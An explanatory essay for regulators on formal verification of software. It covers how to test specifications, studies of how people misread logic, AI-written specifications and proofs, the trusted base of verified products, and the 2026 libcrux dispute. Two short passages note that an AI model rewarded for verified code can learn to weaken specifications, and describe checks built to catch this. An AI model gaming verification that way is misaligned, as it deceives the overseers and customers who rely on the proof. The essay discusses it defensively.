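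Another check is to write bad programs on purpose. Amster and colleagues mention a system called AlphaVerus, which tries to write a trivial program that satisfies the specification. If it succeeds, the specification is too weak.

We can also prove things about the specification itself. Anyone who understands sorting expects the output to have the same length as the input and to start with the smallest number, so a correct specification should imply both. If the specification only requires the output to be in order, the proof about length fails, because an empty list is in order whatever the input was. The proof succeeds if the specification also requires each value to appear as many times in the output as in the input, since these counts add up to the length.

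A more demanding test is to prove that the specification allows only one output for each input. Suppose two lists both satisfy the conditions for sorting [3, 1, 3]. Each must begin with all the copies of the smallest number, and both have the same number of copies, so the lists agree that far. The same argument applies to each larger number in turn, so the two lists are identical. The proof fails for patients sorted by urgency, because two patients can be equally urgent and the specification allows either to come first. The hospital may want the one who has waited longer to go first. The failed proof shows where the specification is missing a decision that the hospital has to make.

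A property can also hold only because the situation it describes never occurs in the model. Suppose the pedestrian crossing has a button, and the property is "whenever someone presses the button, the walker light turns green within 90 seconds". If the engineers forgot to include button presses in their model, the property is true however the light behaves. Specialists call this *vacuity*, and researchers developed ways to detect it automatically more than twenty years ago. A reviewer can ask whether the button is pressed in any run of the model.

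### When AI writes the code and the proof

For decades, proofs were the main burden of formal verification because they took skilled people a long time to write. AI can now write both programs and proofs, and several researchers conclude that the specification has become the bottleneck. Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*. It has always existed, but AI widens it by producing code faster than people can review it, and the code tends to look right whether it is or not. Agarwal and colleagues similarly argue that as AI gets better at writing verified programs and their proofs, the hard part becomes turning an informal wish into the right formal statement.

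AI can write specifications too, and it will probably get better at it, but somebody still has to decide whether the specification is what people wanted. Lahiri points out that the user is the only authority on this. A model that developers reward for producing verified code can also learn to weaken the specification, because a weak specification is easier to satisfy. Amster and colleagues give this as the reason for the AlphaVerus check. So a supplier whose AI writes the program, the proof and the specification gives a regulator very little assurance unless someone independent has examined the specification.

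Agarwal and colleagues measured how well AI models write specifications. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and asked AI agents to specify each one in Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust. The agents could run the verifier and revise their drafts. The researchers then tested each specification on cases with known answers: valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and incorrect outputs. Some cases came from "hacks", inputs that human competitors devised to break each other's programs. A specification passed only if it classified every case correctly.

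One of their illustrations is a program that finds the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list and returns −1 if the number isn't there. Here are four ways to get the specification wrong:

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| It assumes that the list is strictly increasing | The proof doesn't cover lists with repeats |
| It doesn't assume that the list is sorted | A correct program that relies on sorting may fail to verify |
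| It doesn't allow the answer −1 | A correct program fails to verify |
| It allows any position where the number occurs | A program that returns the wrong position can pass |

The first and last mistakes are the dangerous ones for a buyer because the proof still succeeds. The other two usually make the proof fail, so an engineer will look for the cause.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models passed on between 51.1% and 57.8%, and open-source models on between 21.5% and 25.5%. Models often failed on problems that they could write correct programs for. These were the models of spring 2026, so newer ones may well do better. However, the pass rates fell as the researchers added more test cases, which suggests that some of the specifications that passed are wrong. When the researchers asked a language model to judge the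 specifications instead of running them, it missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

Contest problems are also easier to check than most public requirements because they come with a set of correct answers, which a requirement like "cars and pedestrians share the road safely" lacks.

### Translating back without the requirement

When there are no known answers, someone has to compare the formal specification with the English requirement. The direct way is to show a reader both and ask whether they match. Amster and colleagues argue that this biases the reader, because someone who has just read "sort a list" expects the formula to be about sorting and tends to conclude that it is.

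Their tool, claimcheck, therefore divides the work between two language models. The first is given only the formal specification and describes in plain English what it guarantees. The second compares this description with the original requirement and checks whether they mean the same thing. For "in order", the first model could write only that the output is in increasing order, and the second could flag that nothing relates the output to the input. In one of their examples, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list, but the specification kept every position except the last. The first model reported that the result contained "all elements except the last one", and the second flagged the mismatch.

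To test the tool, the researchers assembled 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement, in four formal languages: Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The statement matched the requirement in 1,854 pairs but not in the rest. The researchers made most of the mismatched pairs by deliberately introducing errors into correct ones, so a checker could have scored well just by detecting edits. To prevent this, they also rewrote 1,029 of the matching statements without changing their meaning. In the Dafny part, every program with a mismatched pair still passed verification.

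Each score below averages the percentage of matching pairs that the checker accepted and the percentage of faulty pairs that it rejected. "Hints" are a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches.

| | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with hints | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

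Most of claimcheck's improvement over the hinted model comes from fewer false alarms, and these averages don't show that it misses more faults on Lean. There, the hinted model caught 95.9% of the faulty statements and claimcheck caught 88.4%, so claimcheck missed nearly three times as many. On Dafny, claimcheck caught slightly more. A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, but a missed fault may end up in the product, so an agency that cares mainly about misses could reasonably prefer the hinted model for Lean.

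When the first model was allowed to see the requirement, the share of faults caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, which is the best evidence for hiding it. This fits the idea that a reader who knows what a formula should mean tends to find that meaning in it. The advantage may not last, though. In a related version of the test, a stronger judging model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 91.4 and 94.8 with a single prompt, and the two-step method was within a point of that model's score with hints.

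All the statements in the test were short enough to take in at once, and in Isabelle and Rocq most of the faulty ones were the opposite of the right statement, which is among the easiest faults to spot. The results may not hold for a specification of several hundred pages. Still, the method needs no special software. A regulator can ask an engineer who hasn't seen the requirement to describe the formulas in plain English, then show the description to the people who wrote the requirement, though this works only if the engineer reads the formulas correctly.

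### What readers get wrong

People sometimes misread formulas, even though the formulas have exact meanings. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after a talk about robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, the language used for the crossing's formulas. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of the logic, noticed the mistake.

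Students, and researchers who already knew the logic, did two kinds of short exercise. Some exercises asked for a formula to be translated into English, and others for English to be translated into a formula.

| Group | Wrong when reading | Wrong when writing |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 later students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always", written G. At the crossing, G ¬(C ∧ W) means that the lights are never both green. Without the G, it means only that they aren't both green at the start, so a controller that starts with both lights red and turns both green a second later satisfies it. Someone who reads the shorter formula aloud as "the lights aren't both green" probably won't notice that anything is missing.

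"Until" also caused trouble. In this logic, "the walker light is red until someone presses the button" is false if nobody ever presses the button, because the formula, unlike the ordinary English sentence, requires a press at some point. Half of the first group of students got this wrong, and so did two of the researchers.

The participants worked without tools that check what a formula means, and Greenman and colleagues acknowledge that such tools might have reduced the errors. A model checker would expose the missing "always", but only if somebody thought to try it on the bad controller.

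Older studies of the specification language Z had similar results. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, summarise two of them. In one, students on a specification course recognised the symbols 89% of the time, but interpreted logical implications correctly 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. In the other, computer scientists trained in Z sometimes fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when the formulas were about familiar things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

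### Approving a faulty specification

A reviewer has to read the formulas in a specification correctly, work out everything the specification allows, and decide whether all of it is acceptable. Researchers have often called formal specifications "interpretable" without checking whether people can do this. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, none of which had tested it on people other than the authors.

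They ran a test themselves, with 62 adults. Most came from the general public, and some were specialists in formal methods. Each person saw a small grid on which a blue robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red opponents, who stood still. Next to it was a specification in *signal temporal logic*, which adds numbers and time intervals to temporal logic, so that one can write "between step 0 and step 30, the distance to red is always more than 1". There were three possible answers:

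- every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game
- some plan that satisfies it loses
- no plan can satisfy it

People answered correctly 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who gave the same answer every time would have scored about 50%.

People did well on valid specifications but were wrong more often than right on those that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan, found it and stopped. For a regulator, accepting a flawed specification is the more dangerous mistake, because it means approving a system that can fail.

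The specifications came in three forms: raw formulas, the same conditions in English words with indented lines, and decision trees. The form made no significant difference to people's scores, even though they preferred the English, which suggests that unfamiliar symbols weren't the main difficulty. People who knew formal methods scored higher on average, though their scores varied a lot. The 13 who rated themselves as familiar with the subject were very confident, and just as confident when wrong as when right, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that a specification is correct.

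Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to help people judge specifications by making them work through examples. The game was similar, but the only answers were "always wins" and "can lose", so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Two of the three groups had to draw paths for the robot before answering. To call a specification valid, they had to draw three winning paths that it allowed, and to call it invalid, one losing path. In one of these groups, software also rejected any path that broke the specification.

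| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the differences between the groups weren't significant. The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from drawing, because only 55 people took part, and it lasted a single session. The scores can't be compared with the 45% in the earlier experiment, which had three possible answers.

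Drawing may have been of limited help because three winning paths are weak evidence that no losing path exists. One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the only remaining question was whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. This person was checking a safety property and then a liveness property, without using those terms, by looking for the worst behaviour the rules permitted. Hurley and colleagues suggest that training people to look for such cases could help, and that lawyers or forensic accountants might be good at it.

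These experiments are strong evidence that a formal specification is not clear to everyone who reads it, but much weaker evidence about professional review. Most participants were new to the task, worked alone for about an hour, and had no model checker to search for a losing path. In a certification project, several people may know the system well, examine the same specification for months, and run tools on it. Siu and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about such settings.

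Some of the differences made the task easier for the participants, however. Their specifications had fewer than 100 symbols, and the aim of the game was simple enough for everyone to agree on. Real specifications are far longer, and people argue about the aim. The researchers in the experiment by Greenman and colleagues were specialists of a sort, and they still misread 15% of short formulas. It would be wrong to assume either that professionals make mistakes as often as the volunteers or that experience has eliminated their mistakes.

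### Notations and tools for people who know the system

Replacing formulas with sentences that have exact meanings can help readers. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested a restricted form of English that engineers in the car industry use to write requirements. A typical requirement is "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second", with a standard opening that makes it apply at all times. Software translates each sentence into logic, so there is always a right answer to whether a given behaviour satisfies it.

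Thirty-seven people completed the survey, most of them computer scientists and requirements engineers, and the researchers excluded one who had misunderstood the task. Participants answered 68 questions, each asking whether a timing diagram satisfied a sentence. People without training in the language were right 75% of the time and people with training 79%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers designed many of the questions to test difficult cases, so these figures probably understate how well people handle everyday requirements. Participants gave correct answers 99% of the time for the simplest pattern, "R holds", and 53% of the time for a pattern in which T must follow whenever R has become true and stayed true for no longer than a set time.

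While preparing the survey, the researchers noticed an inconsistency that the language's designers had introduced by accident, and they left it in to see how people would read it. "R holds after at most 1 second" meant that R had to stay true from then on. But in "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second", S only had to become true for some stretch of time. A driver's warning light that flashes briefly and goes out could satisfy the second meaning but not the first. Restricted English is easier to read than symbols, but it can mislead people who feel they already understand it. Experience with logic predicted accuracy well, but experience with requirements did not.

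Another approach is to design the notation for the people who know the system. The best-known case is TCAS II, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and advises them to climb or descend. Hurley and colleagues quote Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who helped specify it, as holding that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in carrying them out. *Requirements specification for process-control systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1994) describes writing the TCAS II requirements in a formal language meant for aviation experts to read and review without being computer scientists or mathematicians. The team worked backwards from pseudocode, an informal outline of the program.

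Their language, the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML), describes a system as a set of states and the conditions for moving between them. States can contain smaller states. For the crossing, a "working" state could contain the four stages of the cycle, and a separate "fault" state could switch both lights to red. A traffic engineer can follow the arrows between states one at a time and ask whether the crossing should behave that way, which is closer to the engineer's usual work than reading a page of temporal logic.

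The university slides *TCAS specification* report that the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, adopted the RSML version, about 400 pages long, as its official specification. This is good evidence that a regulator can work with a formal specification of a large and dangerous system, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the reviewers caught or missed. *Experiences from specifying the TCAS II requirements using RSML* (Heimdahl, Leveson and Reese, 1998) later drew lessons from the project for designing specification languages. If a notation takes too long to learn, few domain experts will join the review, and the specification will have fewer readers who could recognise a dangerous rule.

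Software can also do the translation from English into a formal language. *PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool in which the user describes a system in English, corrects tables of its parts and possible actions, and builds properties from menus. Language models then write the formal model, and a model checker looks for violations of those properties. Ten people used the tool, and another ten could use anything else, including ordinary language models. All had studied or worked in computing, but seven in each group had no experience with the formal language.

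With the tool, 99.6% of the properties that participants wrote were correct, compared with 75% without it. Their models gave the right result on 96.9% of the reference properties, compared with 66.3%, and they took about 13 minutes per system instead of 17. However, the study was small, and the researchers supplied both the descriptions and the requirements, so participants only had to formalize the requirements they were given and never had to notice that one was missing.

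Other tools have people judge examples instead of formulas. TiCoder, which Lahiri describes, looks for inputs on which several AI-written programs give different outputs, and has the user say which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%.

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding Operationalizing Misconceptions in LTL*, apply the same idea to temporal logic. Suppose the requirement is "the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first", and a language model offers two formulas:

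- r ∧ F(G ¬r), which means that red is on now and eventually stays off
- ¬r U (r ∧ X(G ¬r)), which means that red is off until it comes on, and is off for ever from the next state (X means "in the next state")

Few members of the public could choose between these formulas by reading them. Only the second formula allows a light that is off, then on for one state, and then off for ever, and only the first allows a light that is on for two states and then off for ever. But anyone who understands the requirement can see that the light that is on for one state is acceptable and the light that is on for two is not, so the second formula is the right one.

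The tool, called PICK, finds such cases automatically and presents them to the user until at most one formula remains. If none remains, it reports a problem. In a trial with people who had almost no knowledge of temporal logic, it needed a median of 8 to 13 answers when starting with 3 to 9 formulas. PICK can't produce a correct formula that isn't among the candidates, and it may never reveal a flaw they all share. Reviewers who choose among several specifications are also less tempted to approve whatever they are shown, which is why Siu and colleagues recommended trying this approach.

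For a public agency, an approach like this seems more promising than teaching everyone to read logic. Specialists and tools can handle the formulas, while people who know the road, the hospital or the aircraft judge particular cases, especially unusual ones near the limit of what the specification allows. The agency could also measure how good its reviewers are by planting a few faults in a specification it trusts, such as a missing "always" or a list that may come back empty, and counting how many they find.

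## Finding out what a checked proof leaves uncovered

Once people are satisfied with a specification, engineers prove that the system meets it and run the proof through a proof checker. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. (An *axiom* is a statement assumed true without proof.) The check doesn't show whether the theorem is the one people wanted, or whether the product on sale resembles the model in the proof.

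### A proof with 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero. Some of these zeros are easy to find and are called trivial. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part ½, which has many consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's AI, Claude. It has 17 million lines in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check step by step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), though nobody can read that many lines in a day.

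Readers could skip nearly all of the proof, because the checker rejects it if any step, even one on line 9,000,000, doesn't follow from the steps before it. The claim itself is short. According to a map of the release, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, two of its 175,187 files contain the whole claim and the rest are proof.

Somebody has to read those two files and the definitions they use. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a project that teaches mathematicians Lean, shows how easily a statement goes wrong. For example, someone might try to state Fermat's Last Theorem as "If n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false and nobody could prove it. As with the sorting specifications, a mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone defined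 "trivial zero" so broadly that every zero was trivial, the Riemann hypothesis would take one line to prove, and the checker would accept the proof.

Axioms need the same attention, because anyone can add any statement to a Lean file as an axiom, including "the Riemann hypothesis is true". Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge's main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these let a mathematician treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, pick an element from any nonempty collection, and treat equivalent objects as one object.

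The Lean and Mathlib communities checked four things:

1. The statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, where experts had gone over it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that wrote it, well before Alpöge's release, so its authors couldn't have shaped it to fit this proof.
2. The files compile. Dozens of people tried this and got the same exported proof.
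3. The files prove that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file that contains only the statement from Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Alpöge's proof was run through several checkers because a checker can have bugs too, and checkers written by different people are unlikely to share one. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a brief spike in bugs found in Lean's checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with its own proof that it never accepts a false theorem, and it accepted Alpöge's proof as well.

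Other claims that a result was "checked in Lean" are weaker. About 290 of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Xena found that in around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. In other cases the statement is too long to read comfortably. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem about symmetry, but its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the hardest definitions. The specification of a real product also tends to be long and hard to check, more like Axiom's statement than that of the Riemann hypothesis.

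### The trusted base of a product

A valid proof of the right theorem is all a mathematician needs, but someone who buys verified software wants a program that works. The theorem applies to that program only if many other things are also right, and these things make up the *trusted base*. The *verification boundary* separates the parts of the product that engineers have proved from the parts that users have to trust.

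*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes how researchers built HACL\*, a library of cryptographic code in Firefox and Linux. They wrote 245,000 lines in F\*, a language for verified programs, and proved them correct. A tool translates these lines into C, and an ordinary compiler turns the C into machine code. The resulting library contains about 135,000 lines of C and assembly code, plus 1,800 lines of C that nobody has verified. Its users have to trust those 1,800 lines, the mathematical specification, F\* itself, the translation tool, the compiler and the system libraries.

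Over nine years, the researchers twice found bugs in the library's specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, which is just over 1% of the code. These are the recollections of someone who worked on the library, not a systematic count, but they suggest that a small unverified part can hold most of the bugs.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which spread work over many computers and have to keep the data consistent. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. Eleven were in the thin layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, though unverified systems often have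 bugs there. The proofs had worked, so testers looking for the remaining bugs should start with the code, specifications and tools that the proofs rely on but don't check.

### How a product with a proof can fail

Systems with proofs do fail, Swiss internet voting among them. Usually nothing is wrong with the reasoning in the proof.

**A property is missing.** When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it and the router exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. Researchers proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that someone within radio range could still read some of the traffic. The attacker blocks the phone's reply to the third message, so the router sends that message again. The phone then installs the same key a second time, which resets a counter whose values should never repeat under the same key.

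The counter matters because the phone encrypts a message m by combining it with a stream of bits, k, that depends on the key and the counter. If two messages use the same k, the attacker sees m₁ ⊕ k and m₂ ⊕ k, where ⊕ adds bits without carrying. Combining these cancels k and leaves m₁ ⊕ m₂, so an attacker who can guess one message can read the other. The key stayed secret and the theorem is still true, but the specification did not require the phone to install each key only once.

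**The specification can be wrong.** *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examines a library, written in the programming language C, that Amazon's engineers had already verified. The researchers found a bug in the specification of a byte buffer, a block of data with a stated length. When they reported it, Amazon audited this library and related ones and found many similar problems. The researchers also found vacuous checks, like the one for the crossing whose model has no button presses. Some bugs had survived for years, even though a tool had reported that the checks didn't cover all the code.

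**An axiom is wrong or too weak.** The cipher ChaCha20 repeatedly rotates the bits of a number by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. A tool called hax, which translates programs from the language Rust into F\*, comes with a proof library that treats rotation as an axiom. The axiom gives only the type of the result, so the prover can establish only that rotating a 32-bit number produces another 32-bit number. According to Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade*, a program that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places would also pass verification, though the cipher would be weak. An ordinary test with a known answer would catch the error.

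**The translation is unfaithful.** When hax translates a Rust program into F\*, the F\* version stops if a number becomes too large for the space set aside for it. The Rust program also stops when developers run it in debug mode. In release mode, which is what customers normally get, it carries on with the wrong number: adding 200 and 100 in an 8-bit space gives 44. A proof that "the result is correct or the program stops" therefore doesn't hold for the release version. Bhargavan also mentions cryptographic code written to take the same time whatever the secret key is. A compiler can turn it into code whose timing reveals the key.

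**The system's surroundings don't match the proof's assumptions.** The row-hammer attack from the first section breaks an assumption about memory chips. In one system that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the proof assumed that the network would never deliver a message twice. The system's network protocol can deliver duplicates, and a duplicate could leave the data inconsistent.

**Something changes later.** A programmer who edits verified code may break it, and even an unedited proof can stop compiling when the proof software is updated. The website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* publishes 26 small proofs in Lean. Its owners rechecked them in November 2026 and found that two no longer compiled with the newest release of Lean. They also found thirteen statements on their pages that claimed more than the files proved.

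An unverified wrapper around verified code is another common cause, and it played a large part in a public dispute in 2026.

### The libcrux dispute

The company Cryspen developed libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust. It includes ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which signs messages. Both are American standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Cryspen described the library as formally verified and said it offered "the highest level of assurance". In June 2026, the company moved its cryptographic engineering into a spin-off called CE Labs (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026). Later versions of the documents in the dispute use that name for the whole company.

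In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux's ML-DSA produced different keys from the same starting data on different computers. The cause was unverified code used in place of an instruction that some processors lack. Cryspen fixed the bug, but according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), a third party had to file the public security advisory.

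Nadim Kobeissi, of the security firm Symbolic Software, then examined Cryspen's code and found four more problems on 3 and 4 February 2026. Symbolic Software submitted fixes and published the findings on 5 February. One problem was in hpke-rs, a related library that encrypts messages. The library numbered messages with a 32-bit counter, which returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages without raising an error. The library would then reuse its encryption stream, with much the same result as in the Wi-Fi attack.

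A later addition to the post describes a bug in a wrapper. The verified part of the library correctly reported an error when it received a damaged message, but the unverified code around it ignored the error and crashed the program. Somebody had disabled a line that would have handled the error properly.

#### What Cryspen claimed

Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on 12 February that the proofs covered only certain modules, which Cryspen documented in its code repository, and that users also had to trust hax, F\*, the Rust compiler and the system libraries. He said that bugs in verified libraries usually turn up in unverified parts, and he took the blame for the one Valsorda had reported. So far, he wrote, "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He added that Cryspen reran its proofs automatically and had to reverify all the code before merging any change.

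Symbolic Software responded the same day with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, which reports three faults in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM. The simplest concerns rounding. ML-KEM stores some numbers in compressed form and expands a number x of d bits by calculating 3329x/2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. The usual way to do this is to add half the divisor before dividing, then round down. With d = 1 and x = 1, this gives (3329 + 1)/2 = 1665. The specification instead adds 1664, a constant copied from a neighbouring formula that divides by 3329, and gives (3329 + 1664)/2, or 2496 after rounding down. It also expands zero to 832 instead of zero.

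The firm also explained why nobody had noticed. Some proofs took a long time to run, so the developers had put them on a list that the software accepts without checking unless someone changes a setting. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automatic job that changed this setting. The code for converting ML-KEM's data was on the list, but Cryspen's documentation had a "yes" for its correctness. This is hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's account of how Cryspen reran its proofs.

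Within days, Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) described two more faults, both in the unverified code that checks ML-DSA signatures. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, the checker must reject a signature if any of its numbers reaches 130,994. A programmer reorganising the code in January 2025 had accidentally doubled one constant, which raised the limit to 262,066. None of the numbers can exceed 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. The post also describes a fourth fault in the specifications, a definition of multiplication that calculates x × x instead of x × y.

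*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine made messages in the Signal app impossible to decrypt.

#### Who was right

The four faults in specifications and proofs all left the running program correct.

| Fault | What the program did | Would running the proof have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
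| ML-KEM: wrong constant for rounding | Rounded correctly | Yes, because the program and the specification disagree |
| ML-KEM: a missing step in encryption | Included the step | Yes, for the same reason |
| ML-KEM: a claim that 12-bit numbers fit into 1 bit | Used 12 bits | Yes, because the claim is false |
| ML-DSA: x × x instead of x × y | Multiplied correctly | No, because the prover relied on axioms and never saw the definition |

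Bhargavan's sentence may be defensible if "verified code" means only the program that customers run. But most readers would take it to mean that someone had checked the proofs, and nobody had done so for some of the modules that Cryspen listed as verified. Kobeissi is right about this, the most serious finding in the dispute. A proof attempted with the wrong rounding formula would have failed and led the developers to the mistake, so Symbolic Software goes too far when it argues that finished proofs would have shown the program to be correct against that formula. The multiplication fault may also matter less than the firm suggests, because the axioms that the prover used describe real multiplication.

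The nine faults in unverified code did more harm to users. They are consistent with Bhargavan's warning that bugs concentrate in code that the proofs don't cover, but a customer who had read only the words "formally verified" would have had no reason to expect them in the code that checks signatures.

The two sides also quarrelled about conduct. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and merged the same fixes a few days later under the chief executive's name. Cryspen's advisory of 12 February, in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems. Bhargavan had asked reviewers to be patient while Cryspen investigated, and Symbolic Software published its first findings within about two days of making them. Symbolic Software has since released a competitor to hpke-rs. None of this affects the technical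 findings, which anyone can check in the public code.

Cryspen later responded partly with repairs, fixing both ML-DSA signature faults on 4 March and crediting their discoverer. By 25 March it had also filed its own security advisories, according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly sides with Kobeissi.

In April, Kobeissi turned to hax itself in *Verification Facade* (2026), which presents five small programs he wrote to exploit gaps in the translation, including the release-mode gap and the weak axiom about rotation. The programs demonstrate what hax could miss, and aren't bugs found in libcrux. Symbolic Software acknowledges that hax gives real proofs for simpler code, such as loops with a fixed number of steps. It also suggests that closing some of the gaps would require a different method of translation, used by a tool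 called Aeneas. Cryspen later released hax 0.4, which can translate Rust into Lean using Aeneas, and used it to verify an implementation of the hash function SHA-3. That looks like progress on the translation, though customers still need to know which proofs run.

#### Amazon's library

Kobeissi compared libcrux with the verified parts of the cryptographic library that Amazon uses in its cloud service, AWS. He found the same types of failure in both, but the projects managed them very differently. They differed in how systematically they documented the limits of the proofs, whether they ran the proofs automatically and how clearly they described what the proofs covered.

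Amazon Web Services, for example, publishes a table of caveats next to its results. One caveat is that a library used in some proofs accepts certain facts without proof. Another is that the proofs for elliptic curves, a kind of cryptography, use one specification of the underlying arithmetic, while Amazon verified the arithmetic code against a different one, so the overall result holds only under a further condition. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* explains that some of the proofs cover only messages of certain fixed lengths, which the researchers chose to exercise every branch of the code. A message of another length could in principle reveal a bug. Because Amazon documents these gaps, a customer can find out about them without hiring someone to search the code.

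### Keeping a proof attached to a product

A proof applies to one version of a program, and most programs change every week. The basic remedy is to rerun every proof automatically whenever someone proposes a change, and to reject the change if any proof fails. Somebody should occasionally check that the reruns include the slow proofs.

Repairing proofs after a change used to be slow and expensive, which gave developers a reason to skip it, but AI is making it cheaper. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system called CryptoProver that took 11.4 hours and $467 to write the internal specifications and proofs for a library that Signal uses. People supplied the top-level specifications and a fixed set of trusted facts. The researchers also added automatic checks for missing conditions and for edits to files that must not change, in case the AI weakened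 what it had to prove. A supplier that uses AI for proofs needs similar checks.

Rerunning the proofs doesn't show that customers receive the version that passed. Engineers can check this with *reproducible builds*, in which anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. They compare files by their *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. A regulator could ask an independent laboratory to build the verified source and compare its hash with that of the product on sale. If the hashes match, the product came from that source. The regulator still has to trust the compiler, unless the proof is about the machine code itself.

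A device may also run different software after an update or a break-in. *Attestation* helps detect this. When the device starts, a security chip records the hash of the software it loads and signs the record with a secret key that stays in the chip. An inspector elsewhere can compare that hash with the approved one. The inspector has to trust the chip and its maker, and a matching hash shows only what the device loaded, not what happened to its memory afterwards. The hash may also leave out settings, so a crossing could run the right program with its 90-second limit set to 900.

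*Runtime monitoring* checks a product's behavior while it operates. At the crossing, a separate circuit could measure the voltage at the lamps and switch the signals to flashing amber if both green lamps receive power. This would catch a fault caused by rainwater in the junction box. The circuit needs to be independent of the controller, because a monitor that uses the controller's record of the lights would miss a fault in the wiring.

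A monitor can also check the proof's assumptions, which is often more useful because an assumption may fail long before anyone gets hurt. If a driverless car can't brake as hard on a wet road as its proof assumes, it can report this and leave a longer gap to the car ahead, even if it hasn't come near another car. However, engineers have to decide in advance what the monitor should do when it finds a problem. Switching the lights to flashing amber is reasonable at a crossing, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

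### Questions for a supplier

A non-expert can learn a lot from a supplier's answers without reading any of the proof.

| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| What have you proved, in one sentence? | Names the property, the version of the program and the conditions |
| Who wrote the specification, and how did they test it? | Someone independent, or a public standards body; bad programs that it rejects; a review by people who know the field |
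| What do you take as true without proof? | A full list, including axioms and tools, with the evidence for each item |
| Which parts of the product have no proof? | A list of them and of the tests they went through, with the parts that connect to verified code marked |
| When do the proofs run, and do you skip any? | At every change, with none skipped or with the skipped ones listed; outsiders can rerun them |
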